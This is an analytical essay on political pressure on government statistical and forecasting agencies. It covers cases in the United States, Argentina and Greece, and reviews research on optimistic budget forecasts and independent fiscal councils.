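Ritchie had more success after the 1952 election. Sinclair Weeks, the new Secretary of Commerce, wanted the government to be friendlier to business. He was also a director of a company where AD-X2, Ritchie's battery additive, had apparently revived an old battery. On March 4, 1953, Weeks's assistant secretary, Craig Sheaffer, stopped the National Bureau of Standards from distributing anything about battery additives. The department's publications chief told the Bureau to burn every copy of its circular but settled for impounding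 them. The head of the Bureau's photographic laboratory copied the underlying data to make sure it survived. On March 24, Sheaffer asked Allen Astin, the Bureau's director, to resign.

Weeks told a Senate committee that the Bureau had ignored "the play of the market place", which many people took to mean that scientists should produce politically acceptable results. His better argument was that a small firm had little defence against a finding by the Bureau, which could lead the Post Office to stop its mail. The Post Office had done this to Ritchie that February, and lifted the order three days later at Weeks's request. This risk was a good reason to give firms a proper appeal, but dismissing the director did not provide one. Senators also pointed to AD-X2's many satisfied customers. Astin replied that a fleet owner's experience would be useful evidence only if the owner had treated half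 the batteries and left the rest untreated.

As many as 400 of the Bureau's staff threatened to resign. Feeling was especially strong in the divisions that worked on weapons, including guided missiles, whose staff had plenty of offers from industry. Martin writes in *Acid Test* that dozens of scientific organisations censured the dismissal. Detlev Bronk, president of the National Academy of Sciences, probably had the most effect. Weeks wanted the Academy to review the battery tests, and Bronk refused unless Astin stayed in the meantime. Weeks agreed on April 17, the day before Astin's resignation was due to take effect, and reinstated him permanently in August. In October the Academy's committee called the Bureau's battery testing excellent and agreed that AD-X2 had no merit.

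The scientists had saved the Bureau's reputation and Astin's job, which he kept until 1969, but the Bureau still lost staff and work. A second committee requested by Weeks recommended that it give up weapons work, and it transferred 2,000 people to the Army and Navy. It had to rebuild its basic research while its base appropriation was "declining disastrously", according to NIST's *Divestiture and Reaffirmation, 1950-1957*. As far as NIST's historians could tell, the department never lifted its ban on the circular, and the Bureau eventually stopped testing commercial products, the work that had caused the trouble. Ritchie got the postal order cancelled and defeated a Federal Trade Commission complaint in 1956, so he could go on selling the powder.

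### Nixon and the unemployment rate

In February 1971 the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that unemployment had fallen from 6.2% to 6.0%. At the monthly press briefing its spokesman called the fall "marginally significant", which was fair, since a household survey can barely distinguish a change of 0.2 points from chance. Labor Secretary James Hodgson issued a statement at the same time calling it of "great significance". The next month the rate fell by another 0.2 points. Hodgson called this "heartening", but the bureau called the picture "sort of mixed" because employment and working hours had also fallen. Shortly afterwards Hodgson ended the briefings, according to *Four Commissioners*, a chapter of the bureau's own history.

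There was a reasonable argument for ending the bureau's press briefings, because reporters used them to draw statisticians into questions of policy. Geoffrey Moore, the bureau's commissioner, and two colleagues in government had wanted to end them for this reason soon after Nixon took office. Press officers at the White House and the Labor Department objected that doing so would look political. It did look political when Labor Secretary James Hodgson stopped the briefings in 1971, just after the bureau had twice contradicted him.

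That July the bureau reported a sharp drop in unemployment for June but warned that its seasonal adjustment, which removes the usual changes over the year, might have exaggerated the drop. Nixon was furious. Hughes, Matthews and Selverstone, in *Richard Nixon, Charles W. “Chuck” Colson, James D. Hodgson*, transcribe an Oval Office conversation of July 3 in which he asked why nobody had called it an aberration when the rate went up. His objection would have been fair if the bureau had attached warnings only to good news. But when the bureau recalculated the figures with revised seasonal factors, the drop was half as large, so its warning had been correct.

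Nixon's aides wanted to remove Harold Goldstein, the assistant commissioner whose office produced the employment figures. Moore told them he would resign if they transferred Goldstein, according to the Presidential Recordings Digital Edition. In the autumn Moore nevertheless split Goldstein's office in two and abolished the chief economist and chief statistician posts, citing new budget office guidelines on reorganising statistics. In confidential White House memos from that year, an aide reported that Hodgson wanted things to settle down after Goldstein's removal from the briefings. The aide agreed to delay further changes at the bureau because waiting would reduce "the potential for political interference charges". Baker recalls in *The Proud Republican History of Paranoia and Anti-Semitism About Government Statistics* that Nixon also ordered aides to identify the Jews at the Labor Department.

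Congress's Joint Economic Committee began monthly hearings at which bureau officials explained the employment figures in public, and a House committee told Hodgson to restore the briefings at once. Professional associations held their own inquiries. In April 1972, the budget office also formalized an informal practice of holding political comment until at least an hour after the figures came out. But after winning re-election that November, Nixon asked all presidential appointees for their resignations, and he accepted Moore's about two months before Moore's term ended. There is no evidence, however, that anyone altered an unemployment figure.

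### Alabama and Hurricane Dorian

On September 1, 2019, President Trump tweeted that Alabama was among the states that "will most likely be hit (much) harder than anticipated" by Hurricane Dorian. Worried residents contacted the National Weather Service's Birmingham office, which tweeted that Alabama "will NOT see any impacts". The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NOAA’s September 6, 2019, Statement About Hurricane Dorian Forecasts* (2020) found no evidence that the Birmingham office knew about the president's tweet when it posted its own.

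"Any" was a little too strong, because that morning's map gave a small part of Alabama a 5–10% chance of tropical-storm-force winds. But Birmingham's forecasters usually considered a watch, the lower level of alert, at about 30–40% and a warning at 50–60%. They also knew that Alabama's chances had been falling from one forecast to the next, which a single map could not show.

On September 5, Mick Mulvaney, the acting White House chief of staff, emailed Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross to ask for a correction, an explanation or both. Ross was travelling abroad, and his chief of staff called and texted officials at NOAA, the weather service's immediate parent agency, in the middle of the night. The next day a small group at Commerce headquarters drafted a statement, and NOAA (2019) issued it unsigned. In it, NOAA said that the Birmingham tweet "spoke in absolute terms" that were inconsistent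 with the best forecasts available.

Neil Jacobs, NOAA's acting head, told investigators that he and other NOAA staff had objected to that sentence and that the department had overruled them, but Ross and several Commerce officials remembered no objection. The investigators found no credible evidence that anyone had directly threatened to fire people but thought it reasonable for Jacobs to infer that jobs depended on doing what the White House wanted.

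Jacobs saw three options: resign, refuse and perhaps be fired, or stay and soften the wording. He chose the last because he expected the department to publish something worse without him. He may have been right, since he described the first draft as inaccurate and "just ripping" the Birmingham office. But by staying, he allowed the department to publish a criticism in NOAA's name that NOAA's own staff opposed.

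The weather service's leaders backed their forecasters almost at once. On Saturday they emailed all staff in support of every office's work on the storm, without asking NOAA or the department for approval. On Monday the service's director praised the Birmingham forecasters at a conference in Alabama, and the audience gave them a standing ovation.

Formal remedies were slower and weaker. NOAA's acting chief scientist, Craig McLean, and a former administrator, Jane Lubchenco, were among those who filed complaints, according to the American Institute of Physics. *NOAA’s Jacobs Cited for Scientific Misconduct in Sharpiegate* (2020) reports that an outside panel then found that Jacobs and NOAA's communications director, Julie Roberts, had broken the agency's ethics code. NOAA accepted the findings, Jacobs disputed them, and McLean complained that the panel had recommended no punishment. Department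 staff did not give the interviews the House Science Committee requested. The inspector general accused the department of failing to cooperate in publishing her report, and the administration denied the accusation, according to Government Executive (2020). In 2025 the Senate confirmed Jacobs as NOAA's administrator.

There is no sign that anyone changed a forecast, but the statement still disrupted the service's work. Managers at some local offices received so many calls about it that they switched off their mobile phones and lost contact with emergency officials. One Birmingham forecaster was upset enough to ask for other duties for a time.

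### The labour commissioner dismissed in a day

On August 1, 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that employers had added 73,000 jobs in July. It also cut its estimates for May and June by a total of 258,000. President Trump dismissed the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day and accused her, without offering evidence, of manipulating the figures (Mutikani, 2026).

The bureau revises its monthly estimates as late answers arrive from employers, so even a downward revision this large is not evidence of manipulation. By January 2026 it had changed the July figure itself by only 1,000, to 72,000, according to Newsday (2026). Brett Matsumoto, whom Trump later chose for the post, told senators that he thought the downward revisions had technical causes.

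The Senate confirmed McEntarfer by 86 votes to 8 in January 2024. JD Vance and Marco Rubio, who were vice president and secretary of state by the time she was fired, both voted for her (Fortune, 2025). Commissioners serve four-year terms, but she served about a year and a half. Her predecessor, William Beach, whom Trump had appointed in his first term, said that firing her undermined the bureau's credibility.

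Such criticism did not get McEntarfer reinstated, but it may have influenced who replaced her. Trump first named E. J. Antoni, an economist at the conservative Heritage Foundation. Jason Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, called him "completely unqualified", according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Names EJ Antoni to Lead Bureau of Labor Statistics*. The White House withdrew the nomination in September. Matsumoto, an economist who had joined the bureau in 2015, was a more conventional choice. The Senate confirmed him by 51 votes to 47 on August 7, 2026, but the same vote covered dozens of nominees, so the narrow margin is weak evidence of what senators thought of him. He took office four days later, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Brett Matsumoto, Commissioner*. By then the bureau had gone a year without a permanent head.

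The bureau was also short of money and staff. In February 2026 it had recently lost nearly a quarter of its staff and was publishing its monthly state figures on job openings only once a year, according to HR Brew's *Trump’s latest pick to lead the BLS faces challenging job ahead* (2026). A government shutdown had also halted much of its work in October and November 2025. Funding had been falling since 2010, and the dismissal did not cause these problems. But having only an acting head probably made it harder for the bureau to argue for more money and staff.

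Heidi Shierholz, a former chief economist at the Labor Department, believes that whistleblowers would expose any real tampering with the figures. She told Bloomberg Tax that lost trust and withheld resources might do more lasting damage (*Trump’s BLS Pick to Contend With Leadership Vacuum, Staff Losses*). She seems right about whistleblowers in the case of the monthly jobs count, since many people handle it, but they would have less to report if an agency stopped collecting some data.

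### Argentina's price index

Argentina's government changed the figures themselves. Inflation was rising in early 2007, an election year. Guillermo Moreno, the official who policed price controls, had been pressing the national statistics institute, INDEC, to name the shops in its price survey, although the law kept their names secret. The government removed Graciela Bevacqua, who ran the consumer price index, and brought in more compliant staff. For years afterwards, official inflation stayed around 10% or lower, while provincial offices and private economists found rates of about 20% or more.

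A gap this large compounds quickly. If prices rise 20% a year for four years while the official index rises 9% a year, prices end up 107% higher but the index only 41% higher. Payments on a pension or bond tied to the index would then buy about a third less than they should (1.41/2.07 = 0.68). The Argentine government had issued a lot of debt linked to the index, so the gap reduced what it owed its lenders.

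INDEC's staff protested, but the government controlled their jobs and replaced many of them. The government found it harder to suppress rival figures. The economist Alberto Cavallo built a price index from supermarkets' websites, which anyone with a computer could check. When the government fined private economists for publishing their estimates in 2011, opposition members of Congress began announcing the average of those estimates each month under parliamentary immunity. Many Argentines stopped believing the official index, and economists later ran experiments with Argentine households to study how people treat figures they distrust. The rival figures gave people a better idea of inflation but did not correct the official index.

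The International Monetary Fund censured Argentina in February 2013, about six years after the manipulation began. Argentina wasn't borrowing from the Fund at the time, which limited the Fund's influence. The government introduced a new index in 2014, but doubts about its figures persisted. Argentina fixed the problem only after a change of government in December 2015. The new administration stopped publishing the old index, then started another in June 2016, and the Fund lifted its censure that November.

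This history made Argentines suspicious when a new dispute began in 2026. INDEC still weighted its price index using household spending from 2004. With the IMF's help, it had prepared new weights from a 2017–18 survey and planned to use them for the January figures, due on February 10. On February 2, INDEC's head, Marco Lavagna, resigned. Within hours, Economy Minister Luis Caputo postponed the new index "until the disinflation process is consolidated", according to MercoPress (2026). The government promoted INDEC's technical director, Pedro Lines, to run the institute.

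A price index with old weights can understate inflation even when every recorded price is correct. Suppose service prices rise 4% in a month and all other prices rise 2%. If services have a weight of 30%, monthly inflation is 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 2 = 2.6%. With a weight of 40%, it is 2.8%. If these rates continued for a year, annual inflation would be about 36% with the lower weight and 39% with the higher one. The Buenos Aires Times (2026) reported that the new Argentine index would have given more weight to services such as utilities and rent and less to food.

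The government and its critics disagree about whether this was political interference. Reuters' *In Argentina, inflation data dispute kindles fears of political meddling* (2026) reports that Caputo acknowledged Lavagna had left over the delay. But he also said the change of method would make almost no difference to the result, and insisted that there was "nothing to hide", according to the Buenos Aires Times' *Government denies interference after INDEC chief’s departure* (2026). The American Statistical Association's *LinkedIn post on Argentina CPI situation* (2026) accused the government of interfering again and said the new method had been ready for more than a year.

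INDEC still published its January figure, an unwelcome 2.9% for the month, on time using the old weights, according to Fortune (2026). The pressure was much milder than after 2007. But if the new weights made no difference, the government had little reason to delay them until inflation had fallen. Caputo also gave people grounds to doubt any later improvement by choosing the date according to what the index was likely to show.

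### Greece prosecutes its chief statistician

Greece created an independent statistical authority, ELSTAT, in 2010, after years of unreliable deficit figures. Its first head, Andreas Georgiou, had worked at the International Monetary Fund. That November he revised the 2009 budget deficit from the 13.6% of national income that Greece had reported in April to 15.4%. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, accepted the new figure.

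Some members of ELSTAT's board and politicians from more than one party accused Georgiou of inflating the deficit and so helping to justify harsher spending cuts. The timing counts against this theory, because Greece had accepted its first rescue loans, and the cuts that came with them, six months before the revision.

Georgiou's critics used the criminal law against him. Prosecutors pursued him on charges of inflating the deficit until an appeals council acquitted him for the third time in 2019, according to *The Kafkaesque adventure of former ELSTAT president Andreas Georgiou* (Xafa, 2025). In a separate case, a court gave him a suspended two-year sentence for not putting the revised figures to a board vote.

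A deficit is calculated under accounting rules, and a majority vote can't change what the government borrowed, though a board can be useful for questioning a powerful agency head about methods or spending. The International Statistical Institute (ISI, 2025) argues that Georgiou was following the European code of practice, which requires professional independence, when he published the deficit figure without a board vote.

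In 2017 a court also convicted Georgiou of "simple slander", an offence that covers true statements that damage someone's reputation. Greece's Supreme Court annulled that ruling in May 2023, according to Amstat News (2023). In the case about the board vote, the European Court of Human Rights found in March 2023 that Greece had violated his right to a fair trial. The government challenged the judgment in June and dropped the challenge in July. The Supreme Court then reopened the case, with proceedings due on September 19, 2025, according to the American Statistical Association (2025). Xafa wrote on October 1 that the affair seemed to be nearing its end after 14 years.

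The revised deficit figure stood, and Eurostat continued to accept ELSTAT's figures. Georgiou left office in 2015 and spent the following decade fighting the cases against him. Such pressure comes too late to change the original figure, but later heads of the agency who face a similar decision will know what happened to him.

### Which levers worked and which defences held

Weeks's attempt to dismiss an agency head in 1953 failed within a month, whereas Trump's dismissal of McEntarfer in 2025 took effect immediately. In both cases the head was respected, the agency had produced an unwelcome result, and professional societies protested angrily. The outcomes probably differed mainly because Weeks needed something from the people who objected. He wanted the National Academy to put its name to a review, and the military needed the missile engineers who were threatening to leave. The statisticians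 who defended McEntarfer had nothing comparable to withhold from Trump, so their protest did little more than record their disapproval.

Quieter forms of pressure lasted longer. Each came with a plausible administrative reason, which made protest hard to organise. The Labor Department wanted its statisticians to be neutral, the budget office wanted tidier statistical agencies, and Caputo wanted to wait for inflation to settle. Some of these reasons were good. A better test than the stated reason is whether officials proposed the change before or after the unwelcome figure appeared. Ending the briefings partly passes this test, since Moore had proposed it in 1969, but Caputo's delay fails it.

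Staff at the Bureau of Standards and the weather service preserved data, refused to sign documents and spoke up for one another. These tactics were much less effective in Argentina, where the government was willing to replace staff.

Legislators helped in 1971 by holding regular hearings with the statisticians. But senators had earlier passed Ritchie's complaints on to the Bureau of Standards, and in 2019 a House committee could not get the interviews it wanted. An agency that relies on the legislature for protection should expect some legislators to side against it.

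Rival data helps readers most when the official figure is false, but it can also be used against an agency whose finding is sound. A Senate committee's staff asked the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to test AD-X2, and its scientists found one small effect in acid far weaker than a normal battery uses. Ritchie's supporters presented this as evidence for the powder, and the professor in charge had to tell the senators that he did not share that view.

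International bodies acted slowly, but a national government could not dismiss them. Eurostat's approval made Georgiou's deficit figure very hard for Greece to withdraw, because Greece needed its European lenders. The IMF's censure had less force in Argentina, which did not need the IMF's loans.

A different parent department would have helped in only some of these cases. The Commerce Department was a poor place for a laboratory that might find a small firm's product useless, because the department also served small firms. But in 1971, 2019 and 2025 the pressure came from the White House, which can put pressure on an agency in any department. Greece had already moved its statisticians out of the finance ministry when they were attacked through the courts.

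### The cases that leave no record

These six cases became known because somebody resisted, leaked or kept a recording, so they can show how pressure works but not how often it occurs or succeeds.

Known cases can give a very misleading picture of how often forecasters resist pressure. In an invented example, ministers press forecasters 100 times, and the forecasters give in 80 times and refuse 20 times. Perhaps one in 20 of the cases where they give in becomes known, because these happen quietly, and perhaps half of the refusals do, because they cause rows. A historian would then find four cases of giving in and ten refusals, and conclude that forecasters resist 71% of the time, when the true figure is 20%. The error could run the other way if most refusals are polite and private, since a minister who is told "no" and drops the subject may also leave no public record.

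The Bureau of Standards had an earlier case of this quieter kind. In December 1945 its director wrote to two magazines to correct their praise of a waterproof paint called Aquella, and the Bureau sent copies of the letter to more than 20,000 people who asked about the paint. Would-be distributors complained through the governor of Georgia, and in 1946 the Secretary of Commerce retracted the letter. The Bureau then sent out a summary of the test results instead. Nobody resigned and no scientific society protested. NIST's account relies mainly on a memo that a Bureau official wrote for Astin in April 1953, during the AD-X2 affair, so without that later scandal we might not know about the case.

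Even an official inquiry can miss what happened. In 1972 the staff of a House subcommittee interviewed 65 people about the labour statistics dispute and found "no supportive evidence of conspiratory politicization". They did not have the Oval Office recordings or the memo about avoiding charges of political interference. Few presidents have taped their conversations, so similar discussions in other administrations would be much harder to document.

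Recent cases may leave less evidence than older ones, despite email. The Commerce lawyer who typed the Dorian statement kept no earlier drafts, so investigators could not check the conflicting accounts of who had softened it. Roberts had deleted relevant text messages, which the investigators recovered from other people's phones. They could find this out because the statement had caused a public uproar and, the next day, an inspector general had ordered officials to keep their records. If a forecaster quietly left out an awkward sentence to avoid trouble, an investigator would have no reason to look.

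## Forecast errors compared across ministries and independent bodies

Finance ministries in most countries have published budget forecasts that turned out too optimistic. Independent bodies seem to reduce this optimism, but estimates of how much are very uncertain, and some independent forecasters have themselves been too optimistic for years. The evidence comes from comparing past forecasts with outcomes. These comparisons include forecasters who quietly gave in to political pressure, whom histories of such pressure tend to miss. But they can only show that a forecast was wrong, not whether the forecaster made an honest mistake or followed a minister's order.

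### Bias and the size of errors

Suppose two forecasters predict a government's budget balance, as a percentage of national income, for six years. A positive error means the forecast was too optimistic.

| Year | Error of forecaster A | Error of forecaster B |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | +2.0 | +2.0 |
| 2 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| 3 | +1.0 | +2.0 |
| 4 | −2.0 | +1.0 |
| 5 | +1.5 | +2.5 |
| 6 | −1.5 | −1.0 |
| **Average error** | **0.0** | **+1.0** |
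| **Average ignoring the sign** | **1.5** | **1.5** |

Suppose two forecasters, A and B, predict government borrowing with the same mean absolute error, missing by an average of 1.5% of national income a year. A's errors cancel out over time, while B's forecasts are too optimistic by an average of 1% of national income a year. After six years, the government will have borrowed about as much as A forecast, but 6% of national income more than B forecast.

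B may still know more than A. If we subtract a point from each of B's forecasts, the average miss is 1.17 points, which is smaller than A's. B could be a finance ministry that sees the latest tax receipts and adds a point to please the minister, while A could be an outside body working from older data. Replacing B with A would then remove the bias without reducing the typical error.

Many studies report the root mean squared error instead, which gives large misses extra weight. The mean squared error equals the squared bias plus the variance of the errors. For B that is 1 + 1.75 = 2.75, and for A it is 0 + 2.42 = 2.42. B does slightly worse, but readers can't tell from the total alone that bias is the reason.

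Six years are also too few to show that B is biased. An unbiased forecaster whose errors varied this much would have an average error at least a point away from zero over six years about one time in seven. Researchers therefore pool forecasts from many countries, which gives them a larger sample but mixes ministries that differ in many ways besides their independence.

### How optimistic governments have been

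*Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications* (Frankel 2011) makes the broadest comparison, using official forecasts from 33 countries. On average, governments overestimated their budget balance by 0.2% of national income one year ahead, 0.8% two years ahead and 1.5% three years ahead, and economic growth by 0.4, 1.1 and 1.8 percentage points over the same horizons. Errors normally get larger at longer horizons, but they would still average about zero if the forecasts were unbiased.

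Optimism about growth explains much of the optimism about budgets. In Frankel's data, each point by which growth fell short of the forecast worsened the budget balance by about half a point. In three-year forecasts, the growth error accounts for roughly 0.9 points of the 1.5-point budget error. Some of the rest may come from governments spending more than they planned. A finance ministry's forecast is partly a statement of what it intends to do, and ministers may set an ambitious target knowing they will probably miss it.

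The forecasts were most optimistic in booms, when governments seem to have expected the good years to last. They were also too optimistic in slumps, when governments expected a quick recovery.

The sample is limited to governments that publish their forecasts, and 26 of the 33 are European. Many of the eastern European records cover little more than the financial crisis, which few forecasters of any kind expected. When Frankel and a colleague later kept only the 24 countries with at least ten years of data, the bias was still 0.3, 0.9 and 1.9% of national income at the three horizons.

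Official budget forecasts in Canada, New Zealand and South Africa were too pessimistic on average. Canada underestimated its deficits in the late 1980s and early 1990s, then overestimated them from 1994 to 2004. Frankel suggests that the government wanted to reduce the risk of missing a balanced-budget target. Like the treasury in the earlier example, it had more to fear from overestimating revenue than from underestimating it.

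Frankel uses Chile as an example of how to fix the problem. Since 2000 Chile's government has had to meet a budget target that permits a larger deficit when output or the price of copper, the country's main export, is below its long-run trend. Ministers would be tempted to overestimate those trends to justify larger deficits, so two panels of outside experts estimate them. Chile's official one-year-ahead forecasts were too low by an average of 0.8 percentage points for growth and 1.4% of national income for the budget balance, and they did not become more optimistic in booms.

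But these averages run from 1977 to 2009, and 23 of those 33 years came before the panels. The panels can't explain any caution Chile's forecasters already had in the 1980s. Separate averages for the years before and after 2000 would be much better evidence. An error of 1.4% of national income is also a substantial bias, although it is probably less harmful for public debt than an error in the other direction.

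### A British exception

Jonung and Larch (2004), in *Improving fiscal policy in the EU*, compared official growth forecasts in the four largest EU economies from 1987 to the early 2000s. Year-ahead forecasts overestimated growth by an average of 0.8 percentage points in Italy, 0.6 in Germany and 0.4 in France. The British Treasury's average error was almost zero, even though it published its forecast in March, months earlier than the others.

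Small errors in growth forecasts can add up because governments rarely change their spending plans during the year. If a government plans to spend about 45% of national income and growth is half a point lower than forecast, spending as a share of national income ends up about 0.2 percentage points higher than intended. Jonung and Larch estimate that this effect was 0.2–0.3% of national income a year in Germany and Italy. They calculate that it had added more than two percentage points to each country's debt ratio since the early 1990s.

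They proposed that governments should have to use forecasts from an independent authority, and pointed to Belgium, the Netherlands and Austria, where outside institutes already made the official growth forecasts. On average, these forecasts were 0.3 points too high in Belgium, 0.2 points too low in the Netherlands and 0.1 points too low in Austria. None of these averages was statistically distinguishable from zero. The errors were typically about as large as those in Britain, France and Italy, so the institutes' advantage was mainly lower bias, as with forecaster A.

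This comparison is suggestive at best, with only three countries on one side and four on the other. Belgium's institute was only slightly less optimistic than the French finance ministry, and the best record of the seven belonged to a finance ministry. Martin (2013), a critic of a later draft, made the same point about Britain in *Improving fiscal policy in the EU* and noted that the bias was clear only in Germany and Italy. For France, chance alone would produce a bias that large nearly a quarter of the time.

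Martin also doubted that better forecasts would lead to better budgets. Weak coalitions or a fragmented budget process might cause both optimistic forecasts and large deficits, in which case an honest forecaster would not reduce the deficits much. Testing this requires comparing countries with similar political institutions, which is hard with a sample of only four countries.

### When a rule rewards optimism

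Countries that use the euro have promised under the Stability and Growth Pact to keep their budget deficits below 3% of national income. A government that expects to exceed the limit can cut spending, raise taxes, or forecast that the deficit will soon shrink.

Many eurozone governments seem to have adjusted their forecasts, rather than their budgets, to fit the 3% deficit limit. Frankel and Schreger (2013), in *Over-optimistic official forecasts and fiscal rules in the eurozone*, studied 17 European countries, mostly from 1999 to 2011. Before the financial crisis, a euro country forecast a deficit above 3% two years ahead only once, but actual deficits exceeded the limit more often. Euro countries that were already over the limit made one-year forecasts about 1.7% of national income more optimistic than those of other European countries with deficits above 3%. At two years the difference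 was over 2%.

Private forecasters had no reason to keep their deficit forecasts under the EU's 3% limit. In a later draft, *Bias in Official Fiscal Forecasts*, Frankel and Schreger found that private forecasts did not bunch below the limit, so the bunching in official forecasts can't simply reflect the information available at the time. Larch, Malzubris and Busse, in *Optimism is bad for fiscal outcomes*, add that some EU governments used optimistic medium-term growth forecasts to put off budget cuts or justify spending. EU officials still concentrate on forecasts for the year ahead, although the bias is greatest in forecasts for later years.

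Two comparisons over time support this account. In both, the ministries' place in government stayed the same while their incentives changed. Frankel found no sign that countries' budget forecasts were too optimistic in the five years before they joined the euro. Admission depended on their actual deficits, so an optimistic forecast gained them nothing. A separate study of 15 countries found that budget forecasts were more cautious before 1999 than after.

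Frankel and Schreger then asked whether having an independent body that published its own budget forecasts helped. They report that in euro countries, such a body was associated with a reduction in bias of over 2% of national income. This figure probably overstates the difference, because it measures the effect in euro countries relative to the effect elsewhere. Outside the euro, governments with such a body were about 1 point more optimistic than those without one. Adding the two estimates gives a net difference of about 1.3 points among euro countries with a balanced budget and normal output. For euro countries over the deficit limit, the net difference was 2.7 points for forecasts one year ahead and 2.8 points for forecasts two years ahead.

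Those are large effects, but they come from only 15 countries. The data listed what each body did in 2010, and Frankel and Schreger had to assume that it had done the same since it was founded. No government in the sample had a legal duty to adopt the independent budget forecast. The results therefore show how a finance ministry forecasts when another body publishes a rival figure, which is a milder arrangement than the one Jonung and Larch proposed.

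### Independent forecasters who copy the ministry

A forecaster can be independent of ministers and still share their bias. Merola and Pérez (2013), in *Fiscal forecast errors*, compared budget forecasts for 15 EU countries from 1999 to 2007 made by national governments, the European Commission and the OECD, an economic organisation of mostly rich countries. For forecasts made in the autumn for the following year, the mean absolute errors were 1.41% of national income for governments, 1.48% for the Commission and 1.52% for the OECD. The average errors were all within 0.1 percentage points of zero.

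Government forecasts look unbiased and accurate on those figures, but an average error near zero can hide biases that cancel out. Budgets did better than forecast in good years and worse in bad ones. After allowing for the state of the economy, Merola and Pérez found that forecasts were more optimistic in election years. The pattern was strongest for governments, but it also appeared in forecasts by the Commission and the OECD, which do not face elections. When Merola and Pérez also allowed for later revisions to the budget data, the difference between governments and the two organisations was no longer clear.

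Their explanation is that outside forecasters borrow from the government because it knows things they don't, such as how quickly departments are spending their money. An international agency with a small team for each country can't easily separate the inside knowledge in an official forecast from the influence of an approaching election, so if it copies the forecast, it copies both.

How much should it copy? The model in the paper's appendix gives an answer. Let the variance of the error from lacking the government's information be σ²ν, and the variance of the political bias be σ²θ. The best weight to put on a forecast made only from public information is

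σ²θ / (σ²ν + σ²θ).

If missing information matters three times as much as political bias, the weight is 1/(3 + 1), or 25%. The other 75% goes on the government's forecast. When the government adds a point of optimism before an election, the outside forecast rises by three-quarters of a point, even though the forecaster is entirely honest and is doing the best it can. (Merola and Pérez derive the formula for a Commission that can fine governments for straying from public information, but the same trade-off applies to an agency blending two forecasts.)

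In any comparison between a ministry and outside bodies, the gap between their forecasts understates the ministry's bias if the outsiders have absorbed some of its optimism. An independent body therefore needs its own access to government data. Merola and Pérez conclude that national bodies may do better than international ones for this reason. Governments' forecasts improved sharply relative to the others late in the year, when knowledge of actual spending is most valuable.

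Two older studies of American states bear on the same trade-off. Merola and Pérez cite a 1994 study by Grizzle and Klay, which found that forecasters outside state governments were less accurate than those inside. Jonung and Larch quote a 1989 study by Bretschneider and colleagues, which found that forecasts were more accurate where the governor and the legislature had separate forecasting agencies that worked well together.

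### Which countries create councils

Comparing countries that have fiscal councils with countries that don't is risky because governments are not assigned councils at random. The Netherlands has had one since 1945 and Denmark since 1962. Voters and politicians there may care more about honest budgets, and their finance ministries might have forecast well anyway. Frankel cites research showing that Dutch revenue forecasts, which the finance ministry makes itself, have also been realistic. The independent bureau may help keep the ministry's forecasts realistic, or the same national habits may explain both. Frankel and Schreger admit that their results have this problem.

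Selection can also have the opposite effect. A government may create a council because its forecasts have been scandalously bad, and a simple comparison would then make councils look harmful.

A before-and-after design avoids part of this problem by comparing each country with itself. In an invented example, a country's forecasts are too optimistic by 1.2 points a year before it creates a council and by 0.5 afterwards, an improvement of 0.7 points. But suppose optimism in a similar country with no council fell from 1.0 to 0.6 over the same years, perhaps because a recession ended. If we subtract that 0.4-point fall, the council might explain only 0.3 of the 0.7 points.

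Beetsma, Debrun and colleagues (2018), in *Independent Fiscal Councils*, applied this method to 27 EU countries. In the raw averages, budget forecasts were less optimistic by about 0.7% of national income where a council existed, and growth forecasts by more than 0.1 points. After adjusting for lasting differences between countries and shocks that hit every country in the same year, they still estimated a reduction in budget optimism of about 0.7 points, but the margin of error ran from a reduction of 1.8 points to an increase of 0.3. The adjusted estimate for growth forecasts also pointed towards less optimism but could easily have been due to chance.

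They found somewhat better evidence that councils reduce the size of budget errors, whatever their direction. The estimated reduction was 1.1 points, about two-thirds of the average error, but it passed only a lenient statistical test. They found no such improvement in growth forecasts. They suggest this is because many banks and institutes already forecast growth, so a ministry whose forecast strays too far from theirs is conspicuous. Hardly anyone else forecasts the budget in detail, so a council has more to add.

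A council's arrival can still coincide with other changes. About two-thirds of the 39 councils that existed worldwide in 2016 had started after 2007, many of them just after the worst forecast errors in decades. Errors that extreme usually shrink whatever a government does next. A new government might also create a council and reform its ministry in the same month. Beetsma and colleagues looked for an outside factor that would make a country more likely to have a council without otherwise affecting its forecasts, but could not find one.

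EU law may provide a better test. In 2011 it began to require member states to have independent bodies monitor their budget rules, so some governments got a council that they might not have chosen. If forecasts improved there as well, a country's existing preference for honest forecasts would be less likely to explain the improvement. Beetsma and colleagues compared these councils with ones that countries had set up on their own initiative, but there were too few to give a reliable answer. Some of the imposed councils were also short of money and staff, so a weak result might reflect that shortage more than the effect of independence.

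The studies also disagree about budget rules. Frankel and Schreger found that strong national rules were associated with less optimistic forecasts among euro countries over the deficit limit, while Beetsma and colleagues found that stronger rules were associated with more optimistic budget forecasts across the EU. The second study measured the strength of rules differently and covered later years, so both results could be right. But a council created alongside a strict new rule may face a ministry with a greater incentive to skew its forecasts.

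### Competing forecasters in Washington

Several official agencies forecast the United States economy, so researchers can compare agencies without comparing countries. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) works for the president, and the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), founded in 1974, works for Congress. The Social Security Administration makes long-range economic forecasts to judge whether the public pension fund can pay its bills.

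*Explaining Bureaucratic Optimism* (George Krause and Kevin Corder, 2007) compares OMB's forecasts of six economic variables with the Social Security Administration's from 1979 to 2003. OMB's long-range forecasts were more optimistic, and the gap widened with the forecast horizon. Krause and Corder attribute this to OMB's staff and priorities changing with each administration, so that the people who make an optimistic five-year forecast seldom have to answer for it. Pension actuaries tend to stay in their jobs long enough to see how their forecasts turn out.

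The Social Security Administration, the more cautious forecaster, was part of the Department of Health and Human Services until 1995, about two-thirds of the way through the study period. This fits Krause and Corder's emphasis on stability better than a simple contrast between departments and independent agencies. However, the comparison involves only two agencies, and they differ in purpose as well as stability. One makes forecasts for a president's budget, which is meant to win support for a programme, and the other makes them to warn of pension shortfalls.

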